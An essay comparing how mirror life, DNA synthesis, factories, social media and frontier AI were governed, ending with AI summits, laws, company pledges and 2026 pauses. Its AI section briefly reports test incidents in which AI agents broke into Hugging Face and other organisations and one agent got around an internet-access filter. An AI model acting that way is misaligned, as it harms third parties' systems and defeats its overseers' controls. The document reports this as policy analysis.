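Many biological molecules can take left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but living things use almost only one form of each. Chemists can make some of the mirror images, which are useful in drugs because the body's enzymes don't break them down. Some biologists hoped eventually to build a bacterium entirely from mirror-image molecules.

In December 2024 a group of scientists that included some of those biologists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium. It would find less food it could use, but immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could cause fatal infections and spread through the wild. The group also published a 299-page technical report and estimated that the ability to build one was "at least a decade away", according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

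The Asilomar method of starting with strict rules and relaxing them after tests would not help with mirror life. The research organisation RAND argues that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. RAND wants the United States to work with China on shared restraint and thinks that an effort limited to allies could provoke the race it is meant to avoid.

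U.S. funding rules already partly support this norm. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which makes germs more harmful, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms in this category. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal funding for up to five years. Privately funded laboratories are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and according to the policy, stopping them from doing this research would require a new law.

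Scientists impressively argued against creating mirror bacteria, a goal some of them had once held. But the goal they gave up was still far off, and nobody was selling mirror bacteria. Decisions about the intermediate steps are harder. For example, a mirror-image version of the cell's machinery for making proteins would be valuable to drug companies, but it would also bring a mirror bacterium closer.

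### Ordering DNA

Laboratories no longer need a sample of a germ to work with its genes, because they can send its genetic sequence to a company and order the DNA by mail. Private efforts to prevent misuse began after scientists made poliovirus from scratch in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). In 2006 a Guardian journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address.

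Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. It now has 36 members, which hold about 80% of the world market. Members promise to compare orders with a database of dangerous sequences and to check the customer if they find a match, but Berman reports that some members have failed to do so in tests. In 2024, MIT researchers placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, inside and outside the consortium, and 36 of them filled the orders.

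The suppliers are in a prisoner's dilemma. All of them would suffer if one sold the ingredients of an epidemic, but screening costs money and delays orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who works for a company that screens, urges Congress to adopt binding rules. He calls the arrangement "largely an honor system" and complains that suppliers who skip screening may win the order. Governments face a version of the same problem. When California's governor vetoed a screening bill, he cited the cost and the disadvantage to local companies.

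On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how it works:

- Anyone with federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the desktop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
- Those suppliers must check customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified.
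- The desktop machines must refuse any job that such software has not authorised.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

This is the NIH's old method with much more checking. The policy could reach far, since federally funded bodies make up about three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, according to an estimate Berman cites. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. But a supplier with only private customers can still ignore the policy. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports warnings from Kevin Esvelt of MIT that someone could split an order into short pieces among several suppliers, and from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the policy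 leaves out machines already in use. The standards institute may not get the money to do its part.

Bills in both houses of Congress would cover every American supplier. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, and New Zealand also has a bill. But as of April 2026, no country had made screening a general legal duty.

Biologists' own norms held best for recombinant DNA, where nearly everyone worked in the open, published in the same journals and depended on public grants. Biopreparat's scientists worked in secret for a government that wanted the weapons, so colleagues abroad could not pressure them. He Jiankui needed to keep his work secret only until the twins were born. DNA suppliers have no need for secrecy, and most of them accept the norm, but each loses business by following it more carefully than its competitors do. Some of these companies are asking for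 a law because it can fix this problem more easily than a conference can.

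## Factories and social media, two revolutions left to national law

The British Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802, but it had little effect for three decades because nobody was paid to enforce it. Governments have also left social media mostly to national or European law. In both cases much of the harm stayed inside countries that could act alone, so free riding between countries explains less of the delay than it does for climate change. Still, many British mill owners cited foreign competition, arguing that they needed child workers to keep their products competitive, as the economic historian Carolyn Tuttle recounts.

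### Sixty years of slow wages

Allen (2009) estimated in *Engels' pause* that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of their workers. Allen's figures partly support this claim, since profits grew from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to more than 40% in the mid-nineteenth.

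Crafts (2020) wrote *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* in reply to economists who had used Allen's figures as a warning about AI. He calculates that Allen's own methods and sources give growth of 39% in output and 18% in wages. Other historians find faster wage growth, 35% in a series by Humphries and Weisdorf and 46.5% in one by Gregory Clark. If Clark is right, there was no pause in wage growth, but neither Allen nor Crafts thinks Clark's wage data are better than the series they use.

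Crafts also disputes that employers took the gains that workers missed. Suppose a weaver earns 10 shillings a week for making 10 yards of cloth, which sell for 2 shillings a yard. A better loom lets him make 20 yards, but the price falls to 1 shilling a yard and his wage stays the same, so he can buy no more bread than before. He still gets half of the 20 shillings the cloth sells for, so his employer hasn't gained at his expense. The gain went to people who bought cloth, many of them abroad.

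Something like this happened to Britain as its exports became cheaper. Crafts finds that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44.4%. The share going to profits did rise, but mostly at landowners' expense. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson attribute the stagnant wages to rapid population growth. Crafts estimates that population growth on that scale would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier times, so even a small rise in wages was a good result. It seems fairly safe to say that living standards lagged behind output for two generations, but whether factory owners kept the difference is much less certain.

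### Visitors and inspectors

People knew early on that mills could be dangerous. In 1784 a fever broke out around the cotton mills at Radcliffe in Lancashire. Doctors from Manchester investigated, and the county's magistrates resolved not to send poor children as apprentices to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. Sir Robert Peel, a local mill owner, later promoted the 1802 act.

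That act relied on magistrates, who were unpaid local gentlemen, to appoint visitors for the mills in their area. Innes writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that many counties appointed visitors at first but then stopped, and that the visitors rarely reported. Factory owners increasingly failed to register their mills, though Peel went on registering his. The act also limited hours only for apprentices, and as steam engines let owners build mills in towns, they could hire local children instead.

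The table draws on The Peel Web's *Factory Legislation 1802-1878*, The National Archives' *1833 Factory Act* and History Learning's *Factory Laws*.

| Year | Main terms | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1802 | Apprentices in textile mills: at most 12 hours a day, no night work | Magistrates and visitors |
| 1819 | Cotton mills: nobody under 9, at most 12 hours a day up to age 16 | Magistrates |
| 1833 | Most textile mills: nobody under 9, at most 9 hours a day up to age 13 and 12 hours up to 18, two hours of school a day for the youngest | Four paid inspectors |
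| 1844 | Children may start at 8 but work at most 6½ hours a day, women at most 12; owners must put guards on machines | Inspectors |
| 1847 | Women and under-18s: at most 10 hours a day | Inspectors |

According to EBSCO's *Factory Act*, the national government appointed the 1833 inspectors to limit local owners' influence over them, and gave them the right to enter any factory. There were only four inspectors, too few to revisit many of the country's several thousand mills. They also struggled to establish children's ages, because England did not register births until 1837. Surgeons judged age by appearance, and some parents who needed the wages lied. After 1847 some owners worked women and children in relays, which made it nearly impossible to check anyone's hours until Parliament fixed the start and end of the working day in 1850. The early rules were weak, but inspectors could at least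 report how owners evaded them.

### Did the laws reduce child labour?

The economic historian Clark Nardinelli argued that better machines reduced the demand for child labor and rising incomes reduced the supply. He concluded that the Factory Acts "did not cause the long-term decline in child labor" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2023). Tuttle and Simone Wegge wrote that the number of child workers peaked in the 1830s, before the first enforceable law, which they take to be the 1847 act (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2024). But the 1833 act had inspectors, which suggests that it was enforceable too. If so, the peak came at about the same time as the first enforceable law.

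You and Tertzakian (2025), in *Child labour and industrialization*, doubt the rapid fall in child labour that inspectors reported after the 1833 act. The inspectors' reports show the number of children under 13 in textile factories falling from 56,000 in 1835 to 33,000 in 1838. You and Tertzakian took the names of children from the age certificates and school registers of two large cotton firms, Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire and the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, and looked for the same children in the 1851 census. The census had missed about a third of them. After correcting for this in the cotton industry alone, they estimate that textile factories still employed 58,000 children under 13 in 1851.

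Two big firms may not represent the industry, and a corrected census differs from an inspector's count. Parliament had also lowered the minimum age to eight in the meantime. But the Strutts' monthly records are consistent with the new estimate. Children made up 18% of their workforce in 1838 and 22% in 1841, and the number of children fell for good only after 1860.

Technology did not quickly end child labour in the mills either. At Quarry Bank in 1851, children were no longer needed to mend broken threads on the improved spinning machines, but the mill had expanded and employed them in winding, carding and tending another kind of spinning machine. You and Tertzakian think it may even have been easier for large, modern mills to keep employing children, because they could afford to set up schools and organise shifts.

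Much of the laws' purpose was to shorten children's hours and send them to school, which a count of child workers doesn't measure. Before 1833 a ten-year-old could lawfully work 12 hours a day in a cotton mill. By 1851 the children in Quarry Bank's registers, which the law required the mill to keep, worked about half a day and spent three hours at school. So the laws steered factory work, at least in firms like Quarry Bank, even if they removed few children from it. Nardinelli himself credited a later law, compulsory schooling, with helping to end a new rise in child labour in the 1880s.

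### Whether workers needed power

Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* uses this history to argue that new machines do not enrich workers by themselves. The early machines, they write, "did not raise worker incomes for almost a hundred years" (quoted in *Live Long and Prosper*, Loungani's 2023 review for the International Monetary Fund). In their account, employers first used machines to replace skilled workers and discipline the rest, so higher output did little to raise the demand for labour. Later, railways and engineering created new kinds of jobs, and workers gained unions and votes with which to claim a share. Acemoglu and Johnson write that "workers also need to get more bargaining power vis-à-vis employers" (quoted in City Journal).

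Allen's work seriously challenges this thesis, although he largely shares its view of the early decades. He explains both the pause in wage growth and its end without unions or votes. New machines made capital scarce and profitable, and owners reinvested much of their profit. Once investment had caught up with the new technology, wages rose along with output. His model reproduces both phases, which suggests that a shift in power was not necessary, though it can't rule out that one helped.

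The dates also fit the book's argument poorly. Real wages were already growing by 0.86% a year between 1830 and 1860, but most working men could not vote until the reforms of 1867 and 1884, and unions had no secure legal status until 1871. If Crafts is right about labour's share, there was also no large transfer of income from workers to owners for workers' power to reverse later. Another economic historian, reviewing *Power and Progress* for the Cato Institute, complains that it ignores opposing arguments and overlooks the fact that farm and workshop jobs also had long hours.

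Politics did affect what wages could buy. The Corn Laws, which protected landowners from foreign grain, kept food expensive until 1846, and some economists blame them for part of the pause. Allen suspects they were incidental, because his model fits the data without them.

The thesis is more convincing for hours and safety, since no market force obliged Quarry Bank to send its children to school. But Parliament introduced inspectors in 1833, when almost no workers had the vote. Workers' committees campaigned for shorter hours anyway, and they found allies among landowners who had no mills.

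### The liability shield of 1996

American law on social media began with a 1995 ruling about message boards. A New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post, partly because it moderated its boards. The ruling gave companies a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides.

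Facebook did not exist until 2004, and the feeds that choose what each user sees came later. Courts nevertheless applied the Section 230 shield to both. Mondaq's *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?* reports that courts read it so broadly that it protected platforms even when people used them to fund terrorism. One federal appeals court conceded that Facebook directs racist content to receptive users for profit, but called the shield's reach "a question for Congress, not for judges". In 2024, however, another appeals court held that TikTok could be liable for what its algorithm promotes.

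Congress did little. A 1998 law required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13, and platforms mostly complied by asking users to state their age. In 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill on children's online safety, but the House of Representatives never voted on it.

Lawyers then found a way around the shield by suing over the platforms' design instead of the posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent towards a young woman who said she had become addicted. The jury ordered the companies to pay a combined $6 million, and both have appealed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026). Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that in August a federal appeals court held that Section 230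 can be a defence to liability but not immunity from a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that websites of all sizes will now have to fight long, expensive cases before getting them dismissed (Cope (2026), *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*).

Later that month Meta settled with nearly all the states for about $17 billion over ten years, at least $12.1 billion of it guaranteed. News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) reports that the settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and locks the apps between midnight and 6am unless a parent turns the lock off. An independent auditor checks whether Meta carries out the safety measures and whether they work.

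Meta pays roughly $5 billion of the money only if rival platforms accept similar terms. If they do, it must also keep the time limit and night lock for ten years instead of five. Presumably this is because a platform that sends teenagers away after two hours may lose them to one that doesn't. The settlement does much of what a statute would do, but state attorneys general negotiated it and it binds only Meta.

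Courts have ruled both for and against social media companies. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about privacy, a ruling Meta will appeal. In November a California appeals court refused to revive claims by four school districts (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*). New York's highest court then ruled 4 to 3 against victims of a racist mass shooting in Buffalo who had sued the platforms over the gunman's radicalisation. The majority did not decide whether Section 230 protected Meta, YouTube and several others (WXXI News, 2026, *Appeals court upholds dismissal of social media claims*).

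### How much harm?

A government needs to know how social media affects millions of people, not just the one person in a jury's case. The US Surgeon General has warned that more than three hours of use a day can double a child's risk of problems such as depression and anxiety, a figure that CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* repeats. The figure comes from comparing teenagers who chose how much to use social media, so something else about the heavy users, such as trouble at home, may explain part of the difference.

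Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that the use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. That average is tiny, but a minority could still be seriously harmed. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) came closer to an experiment by studying Facebook's expansion from one American college to another from 2004. After it arrived, students' mental health worsened by about a fifth as much as it does when a person loses a job. Those students were older than the children lawmakers want to protect, and they used a much simpler version of Facebook.

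People may also use a platform they would prefer not to exist. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for a month, and the average was about $59. But they would have paid about $28 on average for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave. Each student stays because the others do, as in a coordination game. This gives a government some reason to move everyone at once, even if the harm to each user is modest.

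### Fines in Europe and a ban in Australia

Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has bound the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess and reduce the risks their services create, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025. It fined X €120 million for misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate public record of its advertisements and obstructing researchers. None of these violations concerned teenagers. The US government responded by denying visas to five Europeans, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law. As with the charge on shipping emissions, the EU can make its own rules but cannot stop a powerful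 country from retaliating.

Australia went further by requiring large platforms, since 10 December 2025, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Only the companies face penalties, which can reach A$109.2 million according to Safe on Social's *We Banned Social Media From Our Children* (2026). Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, but the first evaluations found that children's behaviour changed much less.

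Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, is following more than 4,000 children and families. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months. The share using social media with or without an account fell much less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia's Social Media Ban*. About half of those who kept accounts said no platform had asked them to verify their age. Daily use of messaging apps rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. The share of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, as Insights' *Ten Months Logged Out?* reports.

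University of Newcastle researchers surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and three months after it began. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, whom the ban did not cover. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the same trend, the ban reduced their daily use by a little more than the measured drop, but this is weak evidence because the sample is small.

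Peter Malinauskas, the state premier who first proposed a ban, never expected full compliance. In CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*, he said that children were using social media less than they would without a community standard. Speed limits also help even when some drivers break them, but this ban was meant to free children from having to follow their friends online. That requires most of their friends to leave, and so far they haven't. In September 2026 Parliament toughened enforcement. Critics warn that stricter age checks will make more people hand over identity documents and push children towards less moderated sites. Australia's High Court is hearing a claim that the ban violates the right to political communication.

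### Fifty years and twenty years

Cotton mills spread quickly after Richard Arkwright lost his patents on spinning machinery in 1785, and Parliament created factory inspectors 48 years later. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. The EU's rules for large platforms took effect 17 years later, in 2023, and Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in 2025. The United States still has no comparable federal law.

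The delay in regulating social media was shorter but affected far more people. Textile factories employed roughly 350,000 people in 1835, according to the inspectors' figures, whereas Facebook passed two billion users six years before the EU's rules applied.

The Collingridge dilemma explains little of the factory delay, because magistrates had seen enough to act in 1784. The mill owners' power explains more of it, but not all. Manchester, the centre of the cotton trade, had no member of Parliament of its own until 1832, and Parliament created the inspectors a year later. Some large owners may also have welcomed rules that their smaller rivals could less easily afford to follow. Before 1833 the owners had the most influence over local magistrates, who were their neighbours, and a law enforced by those magistrates was easy to ignore.

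Collingridge's account fits social media better. Nobody in 1996 could have studied a recommendation feed, and researchers still disagree about how much harm the feeds do. By the time they had evidence to argue over, the companies were rich and had billions of users. But researchers lacked evidence partly because the companies controlled the data. In 2021 a former Facebook employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research. According to one slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The figure was for girls who already had such issues, so it was weaker evidence than many headlines implied, but outsiders could not have examined it without the leak.

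The United States has not acted since then, partly because of lobbying and partly because of a real disagreement about free speech, which would exist even if the companies had no money to lobby with. Australia began enforcing its law about a year after passing it, partly because it had set up an online safety regulator in 2015. Britain had no factory inspectorate in 1802, and Parliament did not create one until 1833.

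## Attempts to govern advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Governments were much quicker to discuss AI than they had been to discuss factories or social media. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The effect of such a meeting depends on whom its agreements bind, what they require, who checks compliance, and what the penalty is for a breach. Most international agreements on AI since 2023 have nobody to check compliance and no penalty for a breach.

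### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The countries at Bletchley Park, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but set no limits. The practical results were a series of scientific reports led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and new government institutes in Britain and the United States that test AI models for dangerous abilities. The institutes can test a model before its release only if the company lets them.

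At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, made the strongest promise of any summit, at least on paper. Each would publish a safety framework stating which risks it considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. The commitment was voluntary, with no legal penalty for breaking it. Each company also chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had crossed it.

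Later summits asked less of their participants. The Paris summit of February 2025 focused more on investment, and the United States and Britain declined to sign even its general statement. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration mainly about spreading AI's economic benefits. That was nearly three times as many as had signed at Bletchley Park, but the declaration placed no obligations on them.

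### Scoring the companies' promises

Two groups of researchers have checked what companies did after making voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments the Biden administration drew up in 2023. The commitments included having models tested before release and protecting their weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

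The researchers broke each promise into specific actions and gave credit for those they could confirm from public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have good security and prefer not to describe it, but outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they cannot check.

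A high score is also weak evidence that the promise changed anything, because a company can comply by doing what it already did, as with the whaling quotas. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts try to misuse GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it signed the commitment to such testing.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published under the Seoul promise. The other signatories had not published one and faced no penalty. The paper used 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

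Those criteria go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul, so a score of 35% does not mean that a company broke 65% of its commitments. But the frameworks generally failed to specify the point at which the companies would stop developing a model, as they had promised in Seoul. That part of the commitment would have cost them the most to keep.

### Pauses with and without a pledge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made such a pledge before Seoul. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that commitment when it revised the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new terms Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers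 stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

This is the same reasoning as in the ten-country example. It may be correct, but it also means that competitive pressure overrode a pledge that was meant to withstand it.

Five months later, the pauses began anyway. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

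OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that in August it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until the 28th. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber tests and suspended some riskier training for several weeks.

After an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, OpenAI announced another pause in September, this time in nearly all training and testing that let its most capable models use tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its limits (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*,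 2026).

One company weakened a promise to pause, yet both later paused without a promise to do so. This is probably because the dangers that led to the pauses were different from those the promise was meant for. A company whose software has just broken into other people's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop until it has fixed the fault. The 2023 pledge covered dangers that might not yet have hurt anyone, and whose harm would fall mostly on the public. The 2026 pauses are good evidence that AI companies can stop when they want to, which some people had doubted. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for months while its rivals carried on. The companies announced the pauses themselves and decided when to end them.

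Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to accept in September that companies could not do this separately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the speed of development, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own and OpenAI pledged to match it, but neither company could bring about coordination or international cooperation alone.

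### Laws with fines

A few governments have gone beyond promises. The table compares three laws on the most powerful models.

| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the largest general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
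| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days | The state's emergency office receives reports and the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | A new office within the state's financial regulator | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

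For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and about $1 million in California, or 26 minutes of revenue. California's fines alone are unlikely to deter a large company, although a lawsuit by the attorney general would also bring bad publicity and force it to produce documents.

The European duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. It is too early to know how willing the Commission will be to use its enforcement powers, especially after the American reaction to its fine on X.

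Europe has also delayed the part of the law that covers AI used for sensitive decisions, such as screening job applicants or assessing people for loans. These rules were to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay was partly because the official technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready, but companies had also lobbied for it.

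California instead made companies' own promises enforceable, which addresses the main weakness of voluntary commitments. A large developer may write whatever safety framework it likes, but it breaks the law if it publishes one and then ignores it. It can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's change of policy in February would have been legal under such a rule.

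Illinois has also regulated particular uses of AI. Since 2025 it has banned companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, and since January 2026 employers there have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. These laws are narrower, but legislators could rely on existing rules about medical licences and discrimination. In that respect they resemble the cases in *Social Control of Technological Risks* in which regulators did well because a new technology caused a familiar kind of harm.

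The United States has no federal law equivalent to these state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hold back American companies.

China's system is binding too. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article in The Indian Express by a technology policy adviser, describes it as state-directed control by sector, with a registry of algorithms, rules for generative AI and compulsory labels on AI-made content. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover companies' internal research.

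That omission has mattered more since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Regulators have mostly thought of release as the dangerous moment, but a rule that every model be tested before release would not have stopped the breach. California does require large developers to send the state summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. But its definition of a reportable loss of control includes only cases that cause death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face breach probably would not have qualified under that heading.

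### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a voluntary accord that did address what models do inside a company. The companies promised to monitor their own models, set up an internal team to verify the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have independent board members oversee the arrangement. Trump called the promises "morally binding".

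The government later added deadlines. According to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026. By then they must also announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from gaining unexpected access to computer systems. By 31 January 2027 they must set minimum standards for those controls, and a committee of independent directors must have met to review compliance.

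The accord's audits and deadlines make compliance easier to check than it was under the 2023 commitments. Auditors can see records that researchers working from public information could not, and a missed deadline is easier to notice than a vague failure to be careful. However, each company hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, so a company could pass by fully meeting a weak standard. The accord sets no penalty for breaking a commitment. A regulator might be able to act under American consumer law, which forbids companies to deceive the public, but it would have to choose to do so, and that choice may depend on the president, who sponsors the accord.

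### What the United Nations has built

The UN General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 members and two chairs, Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Like the IPCC, it assesses evidence but is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's list of members in February 2026.

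The panel's first report opened the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026. It covered AI's damage to people's shared sense of what is real, among other harms. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights group that had warned of this since 2018, was glad to see it there but pointed out that "naming harms is not the same as governing them". *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) quotes her in a mostly critical account of the meeting. The United States and China attended but were reluctant to make collective commitments. Many developing countries cared less about frontier models than about getting computing power and trained people. Speakers gave little time to military uses, surveillance or the power of large companies, the subjects most likely to divide them.

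Komaitis blames the lack of a common purpose. He argues that the internet's builders disagreed about a great deal but all wanted networks to connect, whereas governments do not agree on what AI governance is for. He has a point, but countries have steered technologies without sharing a goal. Japan, Germany and China wanted different things from solar power, and their policies still made it cheap. Komaitis does not call the Geneva meeting a failure, because it would have been hard to imagine only a few years ago.

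In September the panel published its first short paper on a single theme. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to contribute to its work, as Elbalad News' *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. The panel will probably need their help, because the companies hold much of the evidence about frontier models and the panel has no power to demand it.

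### Twenty governments ask for more

A group of governments asked for something stronger on 21 September, just before world leaders gathered in New York. The statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came from the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It mentions AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during tests and broken into real computer systems, a plain reference to that summer's incidents. It then makes three requests:

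1. Companies should adopt open safety procedures, including "mandatory" testing before release and evaluation by outsiders with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
3. UN members should "explore" an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and call states together when AI's abilities pass certain thresholds.

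Newspapers have reported different numbers of signatory countries. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) gave 22, and Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gave 21 plus the European Commission. The original list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, so it covers 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The list remained open to others.

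The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain's absence was awkward because its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI when Britain chairs the G20, the group of large economies. Some signatories have their own AI companies, but none could compel OpenAI or its main American and Chinese rivals to do anything outside the signatory's own market.

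The statement's demands are also limited. It asks companies to introduce "mandatory" testing without saying who would compel them. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* pointed out, it creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The organisers chose not to ask for a slowdown or a pause. Stubb told Politico that he personally wanted a new body within the UN, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left the form open because some governments distrust the UN. He hoped that the United States and China would eventually join. A more demanding text would have made that even less likely, but the signatories have not bound themselves to anything.

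### The American case, and the reply

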